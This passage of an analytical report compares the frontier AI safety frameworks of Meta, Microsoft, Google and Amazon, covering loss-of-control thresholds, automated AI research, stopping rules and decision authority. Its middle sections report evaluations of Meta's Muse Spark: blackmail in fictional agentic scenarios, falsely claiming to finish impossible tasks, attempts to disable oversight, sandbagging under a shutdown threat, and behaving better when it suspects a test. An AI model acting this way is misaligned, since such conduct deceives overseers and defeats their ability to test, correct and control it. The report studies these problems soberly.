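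The risks Meta chose are also closer to those in California's law than to those in the European Code, which Meta refused to sign. Meta added loss of control, which both sets of rules cover, but not manipulation, which only the Code covers. The match is imperfect because California's law covers radiological and nuclear weapons, for which Meta has not yet set thresholds.

The absence of any law from Meta's change log is therefore weak evidence. The log also omits version 1.1 of the framework, dated July 14, 2025, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The log lists only the documents of February 2025 and April 2026.

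Google's revisions resemble the European Code. The Code asks companies to define and assign responsibility for risks "across all organizational levels". In the governance section it added in April 2026, Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The section gives no names, as one might expect if Google wrote it mainly to satisfy a requirement.

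Google and Meta also promise to review their frameworks early if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework's adequacy, or their own adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". The Code contains the same test. Meta has therefore adopted language from the Code without signing it, either directly or through a source such as METR's example.

Legal duty explains the original template much less well. The four companies already had frameworks with most of the shared elements in February 2025, five months before the final Code and seven months before California passed SB 53. They may have been preparing for regulation, since the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and drafts of the Code were circulating, but the Seoul deadline is a simpler explanation for the timing.

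Amazon also fits this explanation poorly. It signed the Code, but its framework still omits two of the four dangers the Code names. Amazon may be meeting its legal requirements in a separate document, as Anthropic does for SB 53, and it may not have trained a model large enough for California's law to apply. Even so, the new rules have not affected Amazon's framework as visibly as Microsoft's.

### How much did the companies copy?

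Copying is likely when documents share features that could easily have been different. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk before and after safeguards, and releases only those rated low or medium after safeguards. OpenAI, then its closest partner, had used the same four ratings and rule in its first framework in December 2023. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" also closely resembles "Critical Capability Levels", which Google had introduced nine months earlier.

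Google and Meta share more specific wording on AI research. Google sets one of its thresholds at the point where a model's use leads to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Meta uses the same words in one of its tests for loss of control. The companies published these documents ten days apart, so the phrase was probably already in circulation. Google treats accelerated research as a danger in its own right, while Meta treats it as a way for developers to lose control.

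The companies are fairly open about learning from one another. Google lists material from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum among the sources that informed its framework. Microsoft states in its change log that it changed how often it repeats its deeper tests "to align with emerging industry standards". The same log contains equally direct evidence that law shaped the document.

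Copying can be sensible. Few people have experience in testing whether a model could help build a weapon, and a company that adopts a rival's method learns from the rival's mistakes. It is also harder to blame a company for a disaster if it did what everyone else was doing. But if the shared method has a flaw, several companies might miss the same danger.

Outside graders also give companies a reason to match one another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares Meta's framework with the European Code, even though Meta did not sign it, and credits Google with adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks its framework covers. A company that leaves out a risk its rivals include can expect a worse assessment, even if it has a good reason.

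Copying is difficult to separate from legal duty because the rules draw on what companies were already doing. The Code's drafters describe several rounds of revision with feedback from developers in a note on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the Code's safety measures to companies' existing practices. SB 53 requires each company to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, so a company that copies its rivals may also be responding to the law.

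A shared phrase alone shows that two companies' frameworks are related, but not which company influenced the other. Both companies may have taken the phrase from METR or the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders could better judge how much copying mattered if they saw drafts, or if a company revised its framework soon after a rival did, with no new law or test result to prompt the change.

### Do the companies share a belief about the risks?

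The companies' safety doctrines may also have become alike because they studied the same technology and reached the same conclusions. If so, they should sometimes accept burdens that no rule imposes and be able to explain why their doctrines cover some dangers and not others.

The evidence for this is strongest on biological and other weapons. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as the developers that took extra precautions against biological weapons that year. Amazon strengthened its filters for radiological topics after testing Nova 2.0 Lite, although its framework did not require it to. Google and Amazon both made their products more restrictive because of what they found.

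Automated AI research is a less certain case. Google, Microsoft and Amazon covered it before the new rules were final, and the Code does not include it among its four dangers, so legal duty is a poor explanation. The three companies may have independently concluded that AI that builds better AI is dangerous, or they could have taken the idea from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose earlier policies discussed the same danger.

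The companies have done different amounts of work on loss of control. Meta says it identified the outcomes it tests for through internal research and threat modeling, and it has published scenarios and example tests. This is considerably more than SB 53 requires, and suggests that people at Meta take the problem seriously. Microsoft has added the category but so far set no thresholds for it, which is easier to explain as a response to the laws. Meta's addition also came after the laws, so they may have prompted the research or at least its publication.

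Meta's treatment of nuclear weapons is further evidence that it thinks for itself. The other three companies adopted the standard category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Meta decided that nuclear weapons did not yet belong and gave its reasons.

Companies could agree about the dangers and still hold different doctrines. Meta and Microsoft can agree that a model might help someone make a biological weapon but disagree about whether publishing its weights makes the world safer. The lists of dangers in their frameworks can't show whether their doctrines match, because they don't include what each company thinks will reduce those dangers.

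Internal threat assessments from before the laws would be good evidence of shared belief, particularly if several companies reached the same conclusion without seeing one another's work. It would also be good evidence if companies kept spending money on tests for a danger after a legislature repealed the law that named it. Amazon's next framework may offer more limited evidence. If Amazon adds loss of control and manipulation but sets no thresholds for them, it will probably be responding to the European Code. If it adds a danger that no law or rival has named, and publishes the experiments that persuaded it, belief will be the better explanation.

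## Loss of control, autonomy and self-improvement

Microsoft's doctrine starts from the fear that AI could escape human control, but its rules on that danger are the least developed among the three companies whose frameworks cover it. Meta has the most detailed rules, although it long argued that the greater danger was a few companies controlling AI. Amazon's framework does not cover loss of control.

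The rules on weapons and hacking cover what people might do with a model, but people could also lose control of a model through its own actions, which a company cannot prevent just by choosing its customers carefully. If people might never regain control of a certain kind of system, there is a case for not building it.

### What counts as losing control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no realistic way to regain control. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model once it is in use.

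The definitions are worded similarly but cover different cases. Suppose a power company lets AI run its grid for so long that none of its staff could take over. The AI has not deceived or resisted anyone, so Microsoft's definition probably would not apply, but Meta's could. Meta lists this kind of gradual dependence among the threats it is still studying. Microsoft's definition also refers to models in deployment, whereas Meta expects loss of control to be about as likely with a model used only by Meta's staff as with a deployed one.

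Meta does not try to list the disasters that could follow, because it thinks many are unforeseeable. It reasons instead that many routes to disaster pass through the failure of the same few controls, and it sets thresholds for two such failures:

- Meta loses the ability to evaluate a model before deployment. This could happen if AI development outpaced its testing, or if models consistently behaved differently in tests than in use.
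- Meta loses the ability to monitor a model in use, because the model disables or evades the monitoring.

This approach lets Meta check for failing controls before any harm occurs, without having to predict what the harm will be. It works only if Meta has chosen the right controls. Meta names two others, people's capacity to oversee AI and their ability to contain it, but says it cannot yet test for their failure rigorously enough to include them. Meta therefore has no threshold for containment, the center of Mustafa Suleyman's doctrine, and neither does Microsoft.

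Meta's concern with monitoring is hard to reconcile with releasing open models, because Meta cannot monitor or shut down other people's copies. Its framework counts only monitoring failures that the model causes, so a release does not cross the threshold. People as a whole have not lost control, since users can still monitor and switch off their own copies, but safety then depends on the least careful user.

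Google has changed its provisions twice. In September 2025, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported on an update to Google's framework. According to METR, that version had Critical Capability Levels for misalignment. In April 2026, Google DeepMind replaced them with its Tracked Capability Level for "stealth and situational awareness". Stealth means acting without overseers noticing, and situational awareness means a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it.

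The change made Google's procedure lighter, because Google now requires a safety case only for models that reach a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) had described critical levels as those for threats that need the most rigorous governance. However, Google intends tracked levels to catch risks at lower capability, so it may act sooner.

Google can accept a model that reaches the new level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities, or behavioral tendencies, that would make it dangerous. Google could therefore release a model that was able to deceive its overseers if the company had good evidence that the model was not inclined to. Suleyman would want such a model contained whatever its inclinations, though Microsoft has not yet put that requirement in its framework.

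Amazon describes its critical thresholds as capabilities that could cause significant harm to the public "if misused". This description does not cover a model that acts against its developers without anyone misusing it. Amazon looked for such behavior in its simulations with Nova Premier, but its framework has no threshold for loss of control, so it has no standard for how much of this behavior would be too much.

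| Company | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Two outcomes, each with example tests | A way of losing the ability to evaluate models |
| Microsoft | A definition but no thresholds | "Critical" risk if a model can fully automate it cheaply |
| Google | A tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Critical levels for acceleration and for full automation |
| Amazon | Not covered | One threshold, for full automation that leads to severely dangerous models |

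### Using AI to build better AI

All four companies address automated AI research, but for different reasons. Amazon says such research could help solve global challenges, but worries that it could also speed up the development of models that help people make weapons or attack computers. Google DeepMind worries more broadly that it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks of every kind. Meta fears that new abilities would appear faster than its staff could test for them.

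Their thresholds also differ in which models would cross them. Suppose researchers take 100 days to develop an improvement, 95 of them on work that AI could do and five on decisions they keep for themselves. If AI does its part ten times faster, the whole process takes 14.5 days, which makes progress almost seven times faster even though people still make every decision.

This would not cross Amazon's threshold, which requires a model to replace human researchers, or Microsoft's "critical" level, which requires full automation. A company that waits for full automation could therefore miss most of the acceleration. A model this useful might still reach Microsoft's "high" level by completing the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It would be more likely to meet Google's level for research acceleration and Meta's test for a substantial increase in the speed of AI progress.

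Acceleration is hard to measure because progress has no agreed unit. Meta proposes to look at benchmarks in several important fields, such as mathematics and science. It would count progress as substantially faster if, within 18 months, models reached the top of the scale on at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field, each within six months of the benchmark's release. Google may use evidence of how much AI has sped up its own research. It reasons that this should be a good guide to what its models can do, because outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

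Both methods have the advantage of not relying only on a model's performance in special safety tests. But they can detect acceleration only after it has begun. Meta's method could also give misleading results if new benchmarks were too easy or their answers had leaked into training data.

A company may want to use an automated researcher itself rather than sell it, so rules on public release could come too late or never apply. Amazon promises only that it will not deploy a model publicly without adequate safeguards. Microsoft lists its requirements for each risk level under deployment, but it also promises to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses of a model that reaches one of its research levels, but explicitly exempts further development of the model. Meta would continue to develop a critical-risk model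 only if it judged the risks acceptable.

None of the four frameworks limits how much AI research a company may hand over to AI, or how fast progress may be. They set conditions for going ahead, and each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

### Can Suleyman's refusal fit Microsoft's framework?

Self-improvement is one of three abilities that Suleyman has said he would withhold from an AI system. Microsoft's framework would require "further review and mitigations" for a model that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labor, but it does not ban such a model.

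One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish what a model can do from what Microsoft lets it do. Microsoft could build a model capable of AI research but deny it access to the systems that train new models. Suleyman's refusal would then be one of the mitigations the framework requires.

Microsoft's framework is also closer to a ban than it first appears. The company promises to release only models that it rates low or medium risk after safeguards. A model with medium autonomy can do a few hours' worth of software work but needs people to help with complex errors. Read literally, the promise rules out releasing a model that can do all the work of AI research on its own even after safeguards.

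A literal reading would also rule out products that Microsoft's customers are likely to want, because a model reaches the "high" level if it can complete several days' worth of general work on its own. A model can refuse dangerous requests about weapons and remain useful for almost everything else, but an agent that refused long tasks would lose much of its value. Microsoft therefore has a strong incentive to decide that monitoring and stopping conditions reduce the risk enough, even if the model is just as capable. That may be reasonable for an agent that does a company's accounts, but Microsoft could use the same argument to approve an automated AI researcher.

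The framework's promise to pause doesn't settle the matter either. Suleyman believes nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps improving itself, so he would presumably consider the risk unmitigated. But the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment, and the framework doesn't require them to have a guarantee of safety.

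The two positions are therefore compatible if Suleyman means that Microsoft will not let a system improve itself, but they conflict if he means that it will not build a system that can. His pledge of December 2025 suggests the stricter meaning, because it concerned a system's potential to run away from people. In his essay of the previous month, he calls for AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box" but does not explicitly rule out self-improvement.

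On either reading, the refusal is Suleyman's stated position and not a rule in Microsoft's framework. If he changed his mind or left the company, Microsoft could drop the refusal without revising the framework.

### How Meta judged Muse Spark

Meta applied its rules on loss of control to the original Muse Spark and rated the risk "moderate or lower" because the model lacked the combination of abilities and propensities that would threaten its testing or monitoring.

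Meta gave Muse Spark engineering and research tasks to see whether it could speed up AI research beyond Meta's ability to test the results. It solved 42.9 percent of a set of software problems that take a person more than an hour. Meta considers roughly 50 percent a sign of the necessary skill. On 30 machine-learning competitions, it did well enough to earn a medal 15.8 percent of the time, far below Meta's threshold of 60 percent. It beat the best published human results on five of 20 research tasks, though not reliably.

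In the competitions, Muse Spark had up to 24 hours for each task but used less than four on average. Meta took this as a sign of limited ability to work independently, which is probably right. But a model that wasn't trying its hardest might also stop early, and the score alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Meta also tested whether the model could pursue a hidden task alongside its assigned one. The model completed both tasks 36.2 percent of the time without a monitor and 8.8 percent with one. When the monitor could also read the model's reasoning, the rate fell below 2 percent. Meta's threshold for concern was 60 percent.

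The results on propensities were less reassuring. In the Agentic Misalignment benchmark, a model manages a fictional company's email and either faces replacement or has a goal that conflicts with the company's. Muse Spark took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 47.7 percent of the scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Meta's framework gives a limit of 50 percent as an example of an acceptable result for models with more advanced abilities. Muse Spark was under that limit by less than the margin of error.

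Meta points out that the scenarios are artificial and leave the model no ethical way to keep its goal. It also released Muse Spark in a chat assistant that could not act as an agent in this way. These facts are good reasons not to treat the result as a prediction of the assistant's behavior. They justify the 50 percent limit less well, because it applies to more capable models, which Meta may well want to use as agents. Meta calls the figure illustrative and says it may change.

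### What Apollo Research found

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, also examined Muse Spark. It found the highest rate of evaluation awareness, or recognizing that it is being tested, that it had seen in any model. According to Meta, the model frequently called scenarios "alignment tests" and named organizations such as Apollo in its reasoning. It also cited being tested as a reason to behave well.

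Muse Spark misrepresented or concealed something 8 percent of the time on average in scenarios that did not push it to pursue its goal at all costs. The rate rose to 30 percent on impossible programming tasks, where the model falsely claimed to have finished. When Apollo gave it strong incentives, it often tried to disable oversight. Apollo warned that these results were hard to interpret because the model so often attributed its honest behavior to recognizing that it was being tested. Rates in ordinary use could therefore be higher.

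A model's ability to recognize tests matters because developers use tests to predict how it will behave when nobody is testing it. For example, a developer may not know whether its model is always honest or honest only when it recognizes a test. If the second kind of model recognizes 10 percent of tests, an always-honest model is ten times as likely to pass any one of them, so a pass is good evidence of honesty. If the second kind recognizes 90 percent, an always-honest model is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass, so a pass is very weak evidence.

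If a model misbehaves even though it suspects a test, its developer still has good reason to worry. But good results lose their value if the model suspects a test, and companies rely on good results when they decide to release a model.

A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities might also deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. To test for this, Meta told Muse Spark that an earlier version had been shut down for showing too much expertise, but did not ask it to do badly. The model's average score on chemistry and biology tests fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant on two of the six sets of questions. Meta called the results "emerging evidence" of sandbagging, but found too little sign of it in its ordinary tests to change the risk rating.

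After Apollo reported its findings, Meta checked whether Muse Spark's recognition of tests had affected Meta's own evaluations. It compared the cases in which the model mentioned a possible test with those in which it did not, and found a statistically significant difference in three of 20 evaluations. In all three, the model did better when it mentioned a possible test. In one, which measures whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer, it responded correctly 82 percent of the time when it mentioned a possible test and 57 percent otherwise.

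Muse Spark voiced suspicion in only 8.5 percent of the cases in that evaluation, so the effect on its overall score was about two points. A future model with the same gap that was suspicious 90 percent of the time would score about 80 percent in testing but might do the right thing only 57 percent of the time in use. This assumes that suspicion caused the gap, but Meta cautions that something else might explain it. For example, the questions that look most like tests may also be the easiest.

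None of the three affected evaluations concerned dangerous abilities or influenced Meta's decision to release the model. In the chemistry and biology tests, Muse Spark's output mentioned that it might be being tested in at most 2.1 percent of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. When Meta asked directly whether tasks from these evaluations were tests, the model correctly identified about a third of them. The question itself may have prompted those answers, so the true rate of recognition could lie between the two figures or outside them.

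Meta concedes that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone cannot rule this out. Under its framework, once a model passes an initial check of its abilities, Meta must consider whether the model can adapt to tests without detection. Failure to rule this out "with reasonable confidence" counts against the model, so Meta's low rating depends on how much confidence is reasonable. Meta had some evidence besides the test scores. Muse Spark's results in chemistry and biology matched what Meta expected from comparable models, and when Meta told the model to do badly on purpose, a simple monitor caught it more than 90 percent of the time.

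Keeping tests secret may make them harder for models to recognize. In 17.6 percent of cases on public benchmarks, but only 1 percent on Meta's unpublished ones, Muse Spark's output raised the possibility that it was being tested. This may be because its training data included discussions of the public benchmarks or because Meta's scenarios were more realistic. But outsiders cannot check secret tests, so the public must trust the judgment of a company that relies on them.

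Apollo's finding supports Suleyman's argument for putting control before alignment, because controls on a system work whether or not the model has recognized a test. The finding is a problem for any company that accepts a capable model because it seems unlikely to misbehave, as Google's framework allows. But developers also have to test whether their controls hold, and a model that recognizes such a test might not try to bypass them.

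## Thresholds, stopping rules and who decides

Even if every test were accurate, the four companies could respond differently to the same result, because slight differences between their thresholds can determine whether a company has to act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the published thresholds for biological weapons as slight variations on one question: whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific training to get, make or use such a weapon.

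### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a model can complete several days of general work unaided, correcting its own mistakes. It can also give a science graduate meaningful help towards making and using a known biological weapon. Suppose too that the tests are conclusive and that no model already available can do either.

| Company | Help with the weapon | Several days of unaided work | What must follow | Who approves release |
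|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "High" risk | "High" risk | Safeguards must lower both ratings to medium or low | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | "High" risk, if the help is a material factor in an attack | No rating yet, but harder tests | Safeguards must lower the risk to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
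| Google | Critical level if the added harm is severe, tracked level if it is only significant | No level crossed | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at the critical level | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Amazon | Probably below the threshold | Below the threshold | Nothing beyond the usual tests and launch review | Senior leadership |

The model fits Microsoft's definitions almost exactly. Microsoft rates a model "high" for weapons if it gives meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education, who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon, and "high" for autonomy if it can do several days' worth of general work. Microsoft would have to protect the weights against insiders and most cybercrime groups, and could release the model only after safeguards had lowered both ratings.

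Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning that it would be a material factor in the outcome. Meaningful help would probably qualify. Meta gives less weight than Microsoft to how independently a model can work. Its first check for loss of control is whether a model can consistently do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. A model that can do so only moves on to harder tests, such as whether it can do the research of a senior engineer. A model could therefore work alone for days and still get Meta's lowest rating for loss of control.

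Both of Google DeepMind's levels for weapons concern help to people with low or medium resources. The levels differ in whether the resulting harm would be "severe" or only "significant". The outside assessment *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for not explaining the difference.

Amazon's threshold is the hardest to reach, because the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Suppose the graduate has a 1 percent chance of success alone and a 10 percent chance with the model. A tenfold increase is surely meaningful, so Microsoft would rate the model "high" risk. The model would not meet Amazon's threshold, though, because the graduate would still fail nine times out of ten. Amazon could still add safeguards, as it did for radiological topics with Nova 2.0 Lite, but its framework would not require them.

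If the model instead raised the graduate's chance of success to 90 percent, it would almost certainly cross a threshold at all four companies. The frameworks lead to different decisions only for moderately dangerous models, and recent models seem to be in that range. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would materially contribute to an attack, while Amazon's outside reviewers called Nova Premier's abilities necessary but not sufficient.

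The gap would widen if test results were inconclusive. Meta says it designs its evaluations to confirm the absence of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, it gives a model a set of simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. If the model solves at least 75 percent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and will not deploy it before running harder tests. Amazon, by contrast, promises extra safeguards only if there is proof of danger.

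### Putting the thresholds on one scale

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate companies' thresholds into common units in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They compared Google with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they covered only one of the four companies, but their distinction between outcome-based and capability-based thresholds helps explain the different results for the imagined model. A model crosses Google's outcome-based threshold for hacking by adding enough expected harm, while it crosses OpenAI's capability-based one by being able to do certain things. Microsoft's and Amazon's thresholds for weapons are closer to OpenAI's, since they specify what a model helps someone do and not how many people would suffer.

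For hacking and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common unit. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They multiply the with-AI figure by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public and lower for one limited to trusted users. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, which people can copy and retrain.

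Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 1 percent of the time and cause $5 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model offered through a public service raises the success rate to 3 percent, the total rises to $150 million, so the model adds $100 million. If publishing the model's weights doubled that total to $300 million, the model would add $250 million. But if each success caused only $5,000 of damage, the same increase in the success rate through a public service would add just $100,000. A capability threshold could treat the $5 million and $5,000 attacks alike, while an outcome threshold might apply only to the $5 million attacks.

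Anterola and colleagues found that Google's threshold for hacking and OpenAI's "high" level describe roughly the same harm, which makes a common minimum feasible. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. For automated AI research, the three companies' wording was compatible with a single threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress.

There was too little evidence to set a common minimum for biological weapons, which weakens the Forum's case for similarity. Two companies can both write that a model must not significantly help a novice, yet have very different amounts of harm in mind. Nobody can currently check whether they do, because the companies have not said how much harm they mean and researchers cannot reliably estimate how much a given model would cause.

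### How much protection is enough

The companies also set different standards for the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Only Meta gives figures. As an illustration, it says a model should respond safely to at least 80 percent of the dangerous biology requests in the BioTIER test, and to at least 40 percent when testers use typical tricks to get around refusals. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models or riskier releases.

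The 40 percent figure is low. If a trick works 60 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twice has an 84 percent chance of getting an answer. The figure also seems inconsistent with Meta's statement that it needs strong evidence that safeguards withstand attacks before it releases a "high" risk model.

One example Amazon gives of adequate protection is preventing malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. A safeguard that fails 60 percent of the time under attack seems to fall short of this. Amazon might therefore demand more than Meta does from a model that crosses its threshold, although fewer models would cross Amazon's.

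Microsoft rates the model again once the safeguards are in place, using the same four levels. Google judges whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, and may consider how widely it plans to release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. Google could accept weaker safeguards for a small private release than for a public one, which is sensible but makes its standard harder to predict.

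### When a company must stop

All four companies promise to withhold a model from the public if no safeguard is good enough. They differ on whether they would also stop developing it.

Microsoft makes the clearest promise. If it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until mitigation methods improve. The promise has no time limit and, unlike Anthropic's current commitments, does not depend on what competitors do. But Microsoft does not say who would order the pause, or whether the pause would also stop work on the model's successors.

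Amazon promises not to deploy the model, but METR found no condition in Amazon's framework for halting development. Under that framework, Amazon could keep training the model or start a more capable one while it looked for safeguards. Amazon also signed the European Code of Practice, which, as METR quotes it, allows signatories to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Amazon may therefore have to halt development of models that the Code covers, even though its own framework does not require it.

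Google makes no explicit promise to pause. Its framework lists the conditions under which a model that has reached a capability level is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of residual risk for further development or deployment". For weapons and hacking, the weights must be secure enough and, before any release outside Google, safeguards must have made the risk of misuse acceptable. To continue developing a model that could help with a weapon, Google therefore needs only to secure the weights, and it can decide that its security is adequate even when it is below the recommended level.

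This distinction makes sense because a model that only Google's staff can use will not help a stranger build a weapon unless someone steals or leaks it. Google also believes its background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by employees.

METR counted similar wording in Google's September 2025 framework as a condition for halting both deployment and development. That seems generous on development, because Google does not say what it will do if a model fails the conditions. The 2026 version tightens the wording slightly by removing "for example" from "if, for example", which had left room for other reasons to proceed.

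### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's promise to stop was once as plain as Microsoft's. In its 2025 framework, Meta said that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, it would "stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". In the corresponding sentence in 2026, Meta promises only to implement the measures in the table, which no longer include stopping.

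| Rule | 2025 | 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for "high" risk | Significant uplift towards an attack or other threat scenario | Could substantially contribute to one | Similar or slightly stricter |
| Response to "high" risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser |
| Test for "critical" risk | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to one | Stricter |
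| Response to "critical" risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Also those likely to exceed Meta's own earlier models in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Stricter |

Meta writes in its change log that "substantially contribute to" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. The new standard is easier to meet, because a model can be a material factor in an attack without being essential to it. But Meta overstates the change for high risk, because the 2025 definition that METR quotes required only that a model provide "significant uplift."

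Meta also broadened some of its threat scenarios. In 2025 its scenarios for high-impact weapons covered only biological weapons, and in 2026 it added chemical weapons. Its scenario for small groups with little skill used to require that they gain both scientific and operational abilities, but now requires only scientific ones. Together, the revisions bring more models and more dangers under Meta's rules but give Meta more freedom to go ahead with a model it has rated dangerous.

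How much freedom Meta has is unclear, because the 2026 framework states the rule for critical models in two ways. The table of thresholds lets Meta continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A later, stricter passage allows this only if validated safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It also says a critical model would need limits on access to its weights too tight for ordinary development to continue. Under that passage, Meta would still have to stop development, at least until the safeguards worked.

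Meta can reasonably argue that a permanent stop makes little sense if it later finds a good safeguard. Microsoft's pause also ends when mitigation improves. But Microsoft states that it will pause, while readers have to infer Meta's pause from one of two conflicting passages. Meta also promises to justify its revisions in the change log, but it gives no reason there for removing the promise to stop.

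The timing of the new rule for "high" risk also raises the suspicion that Meta changed it to allow a particular release. Meta dated the framework April 7, 2026, and the next day released Muse Spark, which it had rated "high" risk before safeguards. Meta wrote in its change log that all thresholds "now permit" proceeding with sufficient mitigations, which suggests that the old ones did not, though it may always have meant that safeguards could make such a model fit for release. It may also have simply been updating an old document to comply with new laws before its first major release in a year. Meta would have avoided the suspicion by changing the rule before it began testing the model.

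### Who has the last word

None of the four frameworks gives anyone outside the company a veto, even if the safety team thinks the safeguards on the imagined model are too weak and the product team wants to release it anyway.

At Microsoft, executives responsible for AI governance would make the decision after receiving a recommendation based on the case that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Staff independent of the model's developers also decide whether to involve outside experts in testing. This gives the safety team a fair chance of being heard, although the executives may delegate their decision and Microsoft does not say to whom.

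Meta named its decision-makers for the first time in 2026. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model's risk level before safeguards are applied. One passage lets either of them approve the release, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. Because Wang has an obvious interest in the success of Meta's models, the decision is not independent, although naming him makes it clear whom to blame if it is a bad one.

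At Amazon, senior leaders would make the decision. Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, according to the assessment of version 3.1.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

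The study contains evidence both for and against convergence. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. If the companies had all been copying the best rules, the gap would have been much smaller. It was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. This is surprising because a company can appoint a risk officer without solving any scientific problem.

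The companies were more alike in how poorly they defined the amount of risk they would tolerate. All twelve scored below 25 percent on this measure, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so two companies with the same rule against unacceptable risk can make opposite decisions about the same model.

The study predates the 2026 revisions, so it does not reflect Meta's naming of its decision-makers. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the updated frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

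Company executives may soon lose the final say over their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If one of these bills passes, the four companies could face the same decision on equivalent models even if their frameworks stay different.

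### How one company's release can lower another's bar

Now suppose that someone has already published an open-weights model that gives the science graduate the same help. Microsoft could then give the new model a lower risk rating, because it considers marginal risk, which is how much danger a release adds given what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weights models.

The argument for the test is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help from existing models. The same argument favored an open release of Muse Spark. It is strongest when the existing models have open weights, because nobody can recall them.

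However, releases that each pass the test can together increase risk a lot. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon without AI, and companies accept any release that raises the chance by no more than two percentage points over what existing tools allow. The first open model raises the chance to 3 percent. The second developer compares its model with the first and raises the chance to 5 percent. After five releases the chance is 11 percent, although every company has followed the rule. If the companies had measured each model against the original 1 percent, the second release would have failed.

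Open releases by Meta and Amazon could therefore lower Microsoft's safety standards in practice, even if its written rules stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

The other companies use different baselines. Amazon compares a model with public tools such as internet search, but does not say whether rival AI models count. Meta's framework covers a danger only if people could not already cause it without general-purpose AI, but Meta defines uplift studies as comparing a model's users with people who have existing AI models. A rival's release could therefore make Meta's next model look less dangerous in a study without removing the danger from the framework.

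Google measures uplift for its misuse levels against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot move a model back below a threshold. Google considers rivals only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether its weights are secure enough.

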